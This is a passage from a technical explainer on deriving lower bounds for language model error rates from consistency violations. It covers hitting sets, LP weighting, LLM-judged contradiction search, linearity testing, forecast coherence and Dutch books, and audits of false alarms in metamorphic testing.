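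For a cluster that is still too large to solve exactly, the tester needs an estimate that never exceeds the minimum number of changes. A MaxSAT solver that runs out of time may have found a repair with 40 changes and proved that every repair needs at least 25. The lower bound is then 25, because a repair with fewer than 40 changes might exist.

Disjoint violations are the easiest to find. The tester picks any violated probe, discards all those that share an answer with it, and repeats until none are left. The number of probes picked is a valid lower bound on the number of errors, even if a different choice would have given a higher one. When every probe has k answers, this number is at least h/k, because the answers in the picked probes form a hitting set. If they didn't, there would be another violated probe left to pick. For pairs, the bound is therefore at least h/2.

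A similar shortcut finds a hitting set, but the set may be larger than the smallest one, so its size is not a lower bound on the number of errors. The tester repeatedly chooses the answer that belongs to the most remaining violated probes, until every violated probe contains a chosen answer. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) cites a standard result that, with m violated probes, this greedy set is at most 1 + ln m times as large as the smallest hitting set. If the tester chooses 30 answers this way for 100 violated probes, h is at least 30/5.6, or about 5.4, so the model has made at least six errors.

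Weighting the violated probes often gives a better lower bound than counting disjoint violations. The tester chooses the weights so that the probes containing any one answer have a total weight of at most 1. Every violated probe contains at least one wrong answer, so the sum of all the weights is at most the number of wrong answers. For the answers X, Y and Z, each answer belongs to two of the three violated pairs, so each pair can have a weight of ½. The weights add up to 1.5, which proves at least two errors, while disjoint violations prove only one.

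Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the best weights quickly. Livshits and colleagues arrive at the same kind of number by allowing a repair to delete a fraction of a record. They prove that, for deletions, this fractional measure can be computed in polynomial time, whereas finding the smallest repair that deletes only whole records is NP-hard even under simple rules. They also show that the measure changes smoothly as someone cleans the database, while a raw count of violations can jump.

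Equal weights need no optimisation at all. If no answer belongs to more than q violated probes, each can have a weight of 1/q, so

wrong answers ≥ violations / q

In the Rhine example, the stated length belongs to all ten violated probes, so dividing ten violations by ten gives one error. If every answer belongs to the same number of probes in the whole set, this calculation reduces to the v/k rule, which therefore holds even though probes share answers. The rule failed for the Rhine because one answer belonged to ten probes and each of the others to only one.

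### Searching for contradictions with a model as judge

A tester may have a long list of claims instead of a list of probes, such as everything a model has written about one event. The contradictions could lie in combinations of claims that nobody thought to check. He et al. look for them with a program that gives some of the claims to a language model, which judges whether they can all be true.

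Checking every pair of claims is not enough to find every inconsistency. Suppose a report claims that exactly one of Anna and Ben attended a meeting, that exactly one of Ben and Carla did, and that exactly one of Carla and Anna did. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. If Anna attended, then Ben did not, so Carla did, and the last claim is false. If Anna did not attend, then Ben did, so Carla did not, and the last claim is again false.

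To find a minimal inconsistent subset, He and colleagues adapt QuickXplain, a method from 2004. The program splits the claims into two halves and runs the judge on one. If that half is inconsistent, the program drops the other half and searches within the inconsistent one. If it is consistent, the program keeps it as background while searching the other half for claims that contribute to the contradiction. It then searches the first half, using the claims it found as background. It repeats this splitting within each half until only the claims needed for the contradiction remain.

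With a judge that makes no mistakes, finding an inconsistent subset of k claims among N takes a number of questions at most proportional to k log N. For a contradictory pair among 1,000 claims, k log₂ N is about 20, while checking every pair would take 499,500 questions. The paper states that checking a whole set can take exponentially many questions in the worst case, but it gives no theorem for this. A perfect judge could determine whether a set is consistent by answering one question about the whole set. Listing every minimal inconsistent subset can take far longer, because the number of these subsets can grow exponentially with the number of claims.

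The tester can find an error floor without listing every minimal inconsistent subset. The tester finds one such subset, sets its claims aside, and repeats the search on the remaining claims until they contain no contradiction. The subsets found this way share no claims, so each contains at least one separate error. In the four-wordings example, this search might find the first and third answers and then the second and fourth, which gives the full floor of two.

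A real judge makes mistakes, and if it declares compatible claims inconsistent, the floor may be too high. Asking several times and taking the majority verdict helps if the mistakes are independent. He and colleagues prove that if each verdict is wrong with a probability of at most ε, where ε is below ½, a majority of R verdicts is wrong with a probability of at most

exp(−2R(½ − ε)²)

For a judge that is wrong 20% of the time, 25 verdicts lower this limit to about 1%. But as the paper notes, a model may make the same mistake every time, in which case repetition doesn't help. The paper's own experiments used one verdict per question.

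Those experiments used groups of about 30 claims with planted contradictions. Mistral Large, a 2024 model, kept only 60% of the claims it should have kept when asked to pick out a consistent set in one go. With the step-by-step search, it kept 98%. However, each planted contradiction was between two claims. On artificial data that also contained contradictions among three claims, the search scored an F1 of only 0.72, compared with 0.64 for asking in one go.

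### The linearity test

Theoretical computer scientists have studied one set of overlapping probes in great detail. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised it for checking programs, and it applies to functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit. To add two strings, one adds them bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0 and 011 + 110 = 101. A function f is linear if

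f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for all strings x and y. One linear function adds the first and third bits. It gives 1 for 011, 1 for 110 and 0 for 101, and 1 + 1 is indeed 0.

The test picks x and y at random and rejects f if the equation fails. Each test is a probe with three answers. The linear functions are the fully consistent sets of answers, and the rejection rate r is the violation rate.

Let δ be the share of inputs on which f differs from the nearest linear function. The strings x, y and x + y are each equally likely to be any input, so each has probability δ of being one where f differs. If f agrees with the linear function on all three, the test accepts. By the union bound,

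r ≤ 3δ, so δ ≥ r/3

If the correct function is linear, a program that fails 12% of the tests is wrong on at least 4% of inputs. This is the v/k rule with k = 3, and it holds even though the tests share inputs, because every input appears equally often.

Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, give the exact relation:

r = 3δ − 6δ² + 4s

Here s is the probability that f differs from the linear function on all three strings. The test rejects f when it differs on one or three of them, but two differences cancel, so the test accepts, just as a flip hides two errors in a complement pair. When δ is small, cancellation is rare and r/3 can be very close to δ. For example, if δ is 1% and s is zero, r is 2.94%, and r/3 gives a lower bound of 0.98% on δ.

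Bellare and colleagues also prove that δ is at most r. With a rejection rate of 12%, the nearest linear function therefore differs from f on between 4% and 12% of inputs. This upper limit did not hold for the chain of 100 wordings, where about 1% of the probes were violations but half of the answers had to change. The linearity test can draw any pair of inputs, so two large blocks of conflicting answers would meet in many probes instead of only one.

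The upper limit depends on the kind of function. *Linearity Testing* (Minton and Moshkovitz, 2010) describes a function on numbers modulo 9 that rounds to the nearest multiple of 3. It fails 2/9 of the tests but differs from every linear function on at least 2/3 of inputs.

A nearly linear function f on bit strings can be repaired without a solver. To find the nearest linear function's value at x, one picks a random y and adds f(y) and f(x + y). *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves that this gives the right value with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is the fraction of inputs on which f differs from the nearest linear function. That linear function may not be the correct one, however. A program that computes the wrong linear function passes every linearity test but is wrong on exactly half of all inputs.

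## Minimum error when the answers are probabilities

A single outcome can't prove a forecast such as "70% chance of rain" right or wrong, so its error is a distance. The distance can be measured from the true probability, which nobody can observe, or from the outcome, written as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and, when asked separately, gives no rain a probability of 0.5. Forecasts are *coherent* if a single set of probabilities could produce all of them. These two are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Whatever the true probability of rain, the errors in the two forecasts add up to at least 0.2, so at least one forecast is off by 0.1 or more. For example, both are off by 0.1 if the true probability is 0.6, but if it is 0.7, the first is exact and the second is off by 0.2.

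With probabilities, the size of the violation matters as well as whether it occurs. If the forecasts had added up to 1.02, they would still have broken the relation, but we could conclude only that at least one of them was off by at least 0.01.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat the same number as a betting profit. A bettor takes the model's probabilities as prices and sells the model two tickets. One costs 70 cents and pays $1 if it rains, and the other costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains. The profit is 20 cents on tickets with a total face value of $2, or 0.1 per dollar. Andrews and Sarkar show that the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of face value always equals the smallest error that at least one forecast must have.

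When a relation links more forecasts, the discrepancy can be divided among more of them, as in the v/k rule. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. At least one of the three forecasts must therefore be off by a third of that difference or more, which is about 0.011.

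A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a set of forecasts exactly when they are incoherent (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). If no Dutch book exists, no further check of the same forecasts can show that they conflict.

### A guaranteed loss of accuracy

The Brier score, the usual measure of a forecast's error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If it rains, the forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 and the forecast of 0.5 for no rain scores 0.5² = 0.25, a total of 0.34. The nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4, has a lower total whether or not it rains.

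| Forecasts for rain and no rain | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The difference is 0.02 both times, which equals the squared distance between the two pairs, 0.1² + 0.1². The model could have reduced its error by this much without any more information about the weather.

The reason is geometric. If each pair of forecasts is a point on a graph, the possible outcomes are (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The shortest route from (0.7, 0.5) to that line meets it at a right angle, at (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the forecasts to the outcome is therefore the squared distance from the forecasts to (0.6, 0.4) plus the squared distance from (0.6, 0.4) to the outcome. If it rains, this gives 0.34 = 0.02 + 0.32.

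With more events, the coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of the possible outcomes. They form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let f be the model's forecasts, g the nearest coherent forecasts and v any possible outcome. Seen from g, the directions to f and to v are at least 90° apart. If the angle were smaller, a short step from g towards v would stay inside the set and come closer to f, so g would not be the nearest point. It follows that

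‖f − v‖² ≥ ‖g − v‖² + ‖f − g‖²

where ‖f − v‖² is the sum of the squared differences between f and v. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives the same inequality with the true probabilities in place of v. It holds because they are coherent too. In the rain example, the squared errors relative to the true probabilities therefore add up to at least 0.02.

When the relation is an inequality, moving to the nearest coherent forecasts can reduce squared error by more than the squared distance moved. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which a forecaster assigns 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a broader event that must happen whenever the first does. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 for both, at a squared distance of 0.08. They reduce the total squared error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does,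 and by 0.48 if only the broader one happens.

For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, while no set scores better than a coherent one in every outcome. De Finetti proved this for the Brier score. Predd and his co-authors extended it to every continuous *proper* scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe.

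The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 expects a score of 0.48 for announcing 0.6, but a better score, 0.47, for exaggerating to 0.65. The guarantee fails in the rain example under this rule because both pairs score 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't, and no other coherent pair does better in both cases.

### Why coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong

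A model that gives rain a probability of 0 and no rain a probability of 1 is coherent, but if it rains, the model scores 2, the worst possible total, while the incoherent pair scores 0.34. A model can also pass several consistency checks by answering 50% to every question, as Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

Making forecasts coherent improves their total score but can make one of them worse. If it rains, moving the first forecast from 0.7 to 0.6 worsens its score from 0.09 to 0.16. The second forecast improves by more, from 0.25 to 0.16, but someone who asked only about rain gets a worse forecast.

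In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) studied a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and had another model write related questions for each one. Before any adjustment for consistency, the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the forecasts for a question and its negation averaged 0.047. If the sum is off by s, the squared distance to the nearest pair that sums to 1 is s²/2, or s²/4 per forecast. The average squared error of these forecasts relative to the true probabilities was therefore at least about 0.012.

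Moving each group of forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%. A language model not trained for this task also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. The largest improvement, 9.3%, came from a model that Yuan and colleagues trained to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them, although it left some violations in place.

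Coherence also differs from *calibration*, which requires stated probabilities to match long-run frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on 70% of them. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example of forecasts that are calibrated but never coherent. In a weather version of this example, it rains on half of all days. A model gives "rain" a probability of 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry days, but gives "no rain" 0.5 every day. The forecasts for each question match the frequencies, but each day's two probabilities add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1.

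Violations that don't cancel out over time do prove a calibration error. If the forecasts for rain and no rain add up to 1.2 on average over many days, the calibration error averaged over the two questions is at least 0.1. All of the error might be in one question, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone. Kato derived stronger bounds of this kind and tested four predictors on two data sets. One of the eight combinations of predictor and data set failed a preliminary test, and the other seven had minimum calibration errors between 0.029 and 0.194.

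### How researchers score violations

In their forecasting experiments, Fluri and colleagues used 380 questions and scored violations of four relations separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They called a violation "strong" if it scored above 0.2, so the rain example, at exactly 0.2, would not count as strong.

| Relation | Violation score | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
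|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | Difference from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | Largest difference | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in one direction | Departure from the expected order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Square root of the difference | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For the first two relations, a strong violation proves that at least one forecast was off by more than 0.1. The average negation score was 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.10 for GPT-4, so their forecasts on those questions were off by at least 0.17 and 0.05 on average, respectively. The Bayes' rule figures look worse partly because the score takes a square root, which turns a difference of 0.04 into a score of 0.2.

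Asking GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering cut its strong negation violations to 2.9%, but strong paraphrasing violations rose to 17.3%. Fluri and colleagues couldn't check whether accuracy changed, because the events hadn't happened yet.

Paleka and colleagues wanted scores that they could compare across relations. Their *arbitrage measure* imagines a trader who replaces the model's forecasts with better ones. The trader's profit is the improvement in the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, and the measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. If the model gives a to an event and b to its negation, this is

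V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For the rain example, V is about 0.043. The trader's best replacement is roughly 0.604 and 0.396, slightly different from the nearest pair under the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when V reaches 0.01, about the value for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. This threshold allows for small variation when a model answers the same question twice. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but their V is 0.057, because the logarithmic score penalises errors near certainty more heavily.

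A second measure, called frequentist, is based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates many possible futures and counts how often each event occurs. It measures how many standard deviations the model's forecasts are from what such a forecaster would produce.

### How closely violations track accuracy

Paleka and colleagues applied both measures to ten relations, using questions settled by August 2024. They drew 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 from news articles, and tested eight models with different prompts. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, exceeded the threshold on 58% of the negation pairs from the websites.

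They then compared each forecaster's average violation score with its average Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Relation (arbitrage measure) | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
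| All ten relations combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The frequentist measure did better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Some of this correlation probably reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores.

These correlations depend on the models and questions that the researchers chose, whereas the guarantee is arithmetic and applies to any incoherent forecasts from any model. On the news questions, forecasters with larger negation violations tended to have better Brier scores, even though each violation still meant that some loss was avoidable.

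Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini related questions, applies the trader's corrections and returns the corrected answer to the original question. It became more consistent on the relations it used, but not reliably more accurate. The guarantee covers the whole group of forecasts, so it doesn't ensure that the one forecast returned will improve. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after a small model was trained to forecast, its arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, but its negation violations rose by 46%.

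Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match between consistency and accuracy when they asked 15 models about next-day stock returns. The rank correlation between guaranteed betting profit and Brier score was 0.91. However, the profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training. The profit also depended on the prompt. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, it almost disappeared when the researchers put all 14 questions about a stock in one message, and it rose when they added an irrelevant remark that a phone battery was at 70%.

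Comparisons between models don't show which of a single model's answers to distrust. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) studied this problem using questions with exact true probabilities. One question asked how likely a textile plant was to close, given conflicting newspaper reports. Separate conversations asked how likely one of the newspapers was to be careful, and how likely the plant was to close if that newspaper was careful and if it was careless. The correct answers combine to give the true probability of closure: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

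In all seven models tested, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when it was further from the combined answer, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly guaranteed, because the gap between the two answers can never exceed the sum of their errors. When the gap was large, the combined answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5, so a large gap alone does not show which answer to trust.

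## When a violation does not prove an error

Every error floor so far assumes that the consistency relations are sound. If a relation isn't sound, a model can violate it with answers that are all correct, and the tester counts an error where there is none. Suppose a tester asks for the largest city in Turkey, and a program rewords the question as "What is the main city in Turkey?" A model that answers "Istanbul" to the first and "Ankara" to the second may be right both times.

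This problem rarely arises in arithmetic. Cho and colleagues give the example of x² = (−x)², which has no exceptions. A program can compute −x and compare the two squares exactly, but no program can reword a question or compare two sentences with the same precision.

### How correct answers can violate a relation

A rewording can change the correct answer. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings leaves the answer the same, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review might change it if the task is to score how positive the review is. "Superb" is stronger praise, so two different scores can both be right.

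Automatic checks don't catch every such change. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) had one model edit texts and another estimate whether the original and edited texts implied each other. One sample edit turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The second model scored this edit 0.65 out of 1, far above the acceptance threshold of 0.08. A model that labels the original sentence positive and the edited one negative has arguably made no mistake.

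Some relations require the answer to change after an edit, but the edit may be too small to change the correct answer. One relation that Cho and colleagues tested removes keywords from a text and requires a different output. Models violated it in 39% of tests. But a review that calls a film dull, slow and badly acted is still negative without the word "dull", so a model that gives the same answer for both versions can be right.

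Complement pairs fail when both claims are true or both are false. Gorbett and colleagues write that a malformed pair "breaks the guarantee rather than merely weakening it". If x and y are equal, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" are both false, and a model that correctly rejects both appears to contradict itself. Writing the second claim as "x is not larger than y" avoids the problem. If a review contains as much praise as criticism, "this review is positive" and "this review is negative" might both be defensible. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs from a set of film reviews, and note that the claims are complementary only because the data set labels every review positive or negative. They left out TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, partly because a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question are not logical complements.

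A question can also have several correct answers. Asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model might say "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are true. Declining to answer can also produce a violation without an error. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put reworded questions to 13 models and found conflicting results in up to 47% of the sets of rewordings. For factual questions, they graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted a set as inconsistent if it contained two different grades. A model that answers one wording correctly and says "I don't know" to another is inconsistent by this measure but has given no wrong answer.

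Finally, the tester can misread two equivalent answers as different. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar free-text answers were, treating answers as equivalent above 0.8 and as different below 0.4. The model often failed to match "unknown" with a longer reply that meant the same thing. Terragni observes that such a score in effect becomes part of the test. The same is true of a language model that judges whether answers agree.

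### Random variation is not an excuse

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can receive different answers. One relation in the study by Cho and colleagues leaves the input unchanged and requires the same output twice. Models violated it in 10% of tests, compared with 17% for paraphrases.

If a question has only one correct answer and the model really gave two different ones, at least one was wrong, whatever caused the difference, and a user could have received that wrong answer. Some of the violations in the 10% probably came from misread answers, but that is not a reason to dismiss the whole figure as noise.

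Faghih and colleagues turned off random sampling, so any change in the answers had to come from the wording. This helps explain an inconsistency, but the lower bound on the error rate doesn't depend on the explanation. It applies to whichever sampling setting the tester used.

A tester who repeats a probe has to count every answer. If a pair of questions is asked ten times and the answers contradict each other once, that proves at least one of the twenty answers is wrong. Counting the pair as violated and dividing by only two answers would make the lower bound on the error rate far too high.

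### A manual check of about 950 violations

The 18% violation rate that Cho and colleagues reported is an average. Rates for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%, with a median of 15%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models, at 14%, followed by Llama 3.1 70B at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%.

To find out how many violations were genuine, the researchers drew three at random from every combination of model, task and relation. One of the three authors checked each violation's inputs, outputs and relation, then marked it as a genuine fault or as one of six kinds of false alarm.

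The paper reports 937 violations for this check in its introduction but 967 in the section that describes it. The sampling rule allows at most three violations for each combination of task, relation and model, so with 108 task-relation pairings and three models the maximum is 972. The larger figure is probably right, because it requires only a few combinations to have had fewer than three violations. Terragni's later column repeats 937.

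About 62% of the violations were genuine. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the testing software, adds that the share of false alarms varied by relation and task, from 0% to 70%. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the input too much or too little. For example, a program that introduces spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Only one violation came from a relation that made no sense for its input.

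Problems in comparing answers depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Violation rate | False alarms from comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 12% | Unrecognised ways of saying "unknown" caused 31% of this task's false alarms |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 17% | None, because there are only three possible answers |
| Scoring how positive a text is | 25% | Few, because the answers are numbers |
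| Naming the relation between two things | 32% | Several correct answers caused 24% of this task's false alarms |

A high violation rate doesn't by itself show that a relation is unsound. The relation with the 80% rate swaps the two members of a one-way relationship, such as a parent and a child, and requires the model to name the opposite relationship. Cho and colleagues list it among the relations with few false alarms.

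Repeating the tests doesn't separate genuine violations from false alarms either. The researchers ran all 99,099 violated tests nine more times. Of these, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in at least six. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the genuine ones failed every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit. This makes sense, because if an edit changes the correct answer, a reliable model will answer the original and edited questions differently in every run.

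Cho and colleagues collected false-alarm rates from earlier studies of language software. The rates ranged from 0% to 57%, with the highest in machine translation.

### Correcting the floor

If a tester knows that at least a share q of the violations is genuine, correcting the floor is simple. Of the vN violations among N probes, only the genuine ones, at least qvN, prove an error, so the v/k rule becomes

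e ≥ qvN / kN = qv/k

With v = 18%, q = 0.62 and k = 2, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.62 × 0.18 / 2, or about 5.6%. Treating every violation as genuine would raise it to 9%.

These numbers come from Cho and colleagues, but the 5.6% only illustrates the formula and is not a lower bound on their models' error rates. They sampled every combination equally so that relations with many violations would not dominate the check. The 62% is therefore an average over combinations, and the share of all violations that are genuine may differ. For example, the keyword-removal relation produced about 9% of all violations but less than 4% of those checked (at most 36).

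Suppose, for example, that one relation produces 900 violations, of which 40% are genuine, and another produces 100, of which 90% are genuine. Checking equal numbers from each would give an average estimate of 65% for q. But only 360 + 90 = 450 of the 1,000 violations are genuine, so the correct q is 45%.

Like the v/k rule, the formula requires probes that share no answers. Cho and colleagues' probes may share answers where they applied several relations to the same input.

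### Auditing a sample of violations

A tester can estimate q by checking a uniform random sample of all violations. Relations that produce more violations then contribute more of the sample.

For each violation, the reviewer decides whether all the answers could be correct. This takes no answer key, because the reviewer doesn't have to decide which answer is wrong. In one example from *LLMORPH*, GPT-4o was asked which geological features glaciers form, using only a passage that said the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. It answered "unknown", but when the software added some spaces to the text, it answered "cirque". Cho and colleagues argue that "unknown" is correct because glaciers do not form cirques. Glaciers do form cirques, by eroding the rock, although the passage doesn't mention it. The violation is still genuine, because extra spaces can't change the correct answer.

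Reviewers will disagree about some cases. In Chen and Besenk's study, for example, annotators agreed only moderately on which edits were valid. To avoid setting the lower bound too high, the tester should count doubtful violations as false alarms, perhaps by accepting a violation only if two reviewers independently judge it genuine.

Suppose 1,000 pairs of questions produce 180 violations, and reviewers find that 62 out of a random sample of 100 are genuine. Using 0.62 for q would ignore the chance that the sample was unusually favourable. The lower Clopper–Pearson limit, from the usual 95% interval, is about 0.52. The floor for the 2,000 recorded answers is therefore

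0.52 × 0.18 / 2 ≈ 4.7%

The 62 confirmed violations alone prove at least 62 wrong answers, or 3.1%, without any statistics. A tester who can check all 180 does not need to estimate q.

A lower bound on the error rate for the larger population of similar questions must also allow for sampling error in the violation rate v. For 180 violations in 1,000 pairs, the lower limit on v is 15.7%. Multiplying this by the other lower limit and dividing by two gives a bound of 4.1%. Each limit is too high at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time.

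An audit may also show that a few relations cause most of the false alarms. The tester can drop those relations and calculate a new floor from the rest, but should then audit a fresh sample. Otherwise the tester will keep some relations only because they happened to produce few false alarms in the first sample.

When probes share answers, the tester can pick a set of disjoint violations and then audit a sample of that set. If the set contains p violations and at least a share q of them is genuine, the model has made at least qp errors. Multiplying the distance to the nearest consistent set by q would not give a safe lower bound, because a single unsound relation can greatly increase that distance. Suppose a model correctly answers "Istanbul" to 50 wordings of a question about Turkey's largest city and "Ankara" to 50 wordings of a question about its capital. If the tester wrongly marks one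 question from each group as paraphrases of each other, there is only one violation, but making all 100 answers agree would take 50 changes.

### Checking the probes instead

Researchers more often check the rewordings than the violations. Faghih and colleagues compared their automatic checks with human judgements of whether two questions had exactly the same meaning, and found 92–98% agreement on about 1,250 pairs. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), human judgements matched the automatic check for 97–98% of 1,072 pairs. In *SPENCE* (2026), a study of database questions, annotators judged a little over 85% of 300 paraphrases to be equivalent to the original.

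These percentages are much higher than 62%, but they describe all probes, while the 62% describes only violations. Unsound probes are more likely than sound ones to produce violations, because a change in meaning tends to change the answer. If 4% of probes are unsound and 10% produce violations, up to 40% of the violations could come from unsound probes.

A check of the probes still gives a valid floor. If at most a share u of the probes is unsound, at least (v − u)N violations are genuine, so

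e ≥ (v − u)/k

For pairs with v = 10% and u = 4%, the floor is 3%. A tester who estimates u from a random sample of probes should use the upper confidence limit for u. This method gives no floor if u is as large as v, so a tester with few violations usually does better by auditing the violations themselves.

Another option is to filter out suspicious probes before counting. A strict filter makes the lower bound safer, but also reduces it by removing genuine violations. In one of Chen and Besenk's tests, deleting an influential word from film reviews changed the verdict of DistilBERT, a small language model, 17.6% of the time. After they filtered out edits that seemed to change the meaning or sounded unnatural, only 1.7% remained. This drop doesn't show that nine-tenths of the original violations were false alarms, because the meaning filter also rejected many valid edits. In a human check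 of that filter, people judged that 179 of the 189 edits it accepted had kept the correct label, but so had 66 of the 108 it rejected.

### Where soundness is nearly free

Complement pairs are safest when a program builds them by a fixed rule. Gorbett and colleagues, for example, took statements and their negations from an existing data set and matched them by the things they named. No language model rewrote the statements, and the tested model only accepts or rejects each claim, so there is no free text to compare. The tester only has to check that the rule has no exceptions, such as equal numbers when the rule treats "larger" and "smaller" as opposites.

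Programs are even easier to compare, because their outputs either match or don't. Valentin and colleagues say that their method for finding errors in generated code never produces false alarms, but their proof assumes that each task description has one correct program.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail even in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises. It lists 12 MBPP tasks whose descriptions are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. One task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and a word, one program might return 7.5, the largest number, and another might return 3, the largest integer, and both would fit the description.

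The exercise's tests show that the intended answer is the largest integer. The lower bound on the error rate is still valid when measured against those tests, because two programs that give different outputs can't both pass. But the "error" may then be a failure to guess something that the description left out. If the person who asked for the program would have accepted either reading, the disagreement doesn't prove an error.

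Ambiguity doesn't always cause disagreement. When Richter and Papadakis repeatedly gave this exercise to Claude Sonnet 4.5, every program it wrote returned the largest number, so the programs agreed with one another but all failed the tests.

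## Why consistent answers set no useful maximum on error

The programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the list exercise had a violation rate of zero and an error rate of 100%. A lack of contradictions therefore doesn't limit how high the error rate can be.

### The range of possible error rates

When a model judges both claims in a complement pair, it can get both right, contradict itself, or flip the pair. A contradiction contains one wrong answer and a flip contains two. If v is the share of pairs with a contradiction and f is the share that the model flips, then N pairs contain vN + 2fN wrong answers out of 2N, so

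e = v/2 + f

The tester can count v but not f. The flips could be none of the pairs without a contradiction, or all of them, so f can be anything from 0 to 1 − v. This gives

v/2 ≤ e ≤ 1 − v/2

For the 100 pairs with 12 contradictions, the error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 94%.

| Violation rate v | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 12% | 6% | 94% |
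| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The maximum is loosest when the model is most consistent, because each contradiction contains exactly one right answer and one wrong one. The 12 contradictions prove that the model gave at least 12 right answers, and nothing else in the data proves it gave more. If a model never contradicts itself, its error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The same is true of longer probes. Suppose a tester asks whether x is larger than y, whether y is larger than z, and whether z is larger than x, for three unequal numbers. Answering "yes" three times or "no" three times is a contradiction, so one or two of the answers must be wrong. Any other set of answers gives a possible order, but all three answers are wrong if the true order is the reverse. If a share v of these probes produce contradictions, the error rate can be anything from v/3 to 1 − v/3.

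When a question is open-ended, even contradictory answers set no maximum on the error rate. A model could answer ten wordings of the question and be wrong every time, whether it gives ten different answers or repeats one.

### Swapping which claim is true

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method based only on the model's answers can narrow this range. Suppose a model accepts "x is larger than y" and rejects "x is smaller than y". Both answers are right if x is larger and wrong if y is larger, but the number of contradictions is the same in either case.

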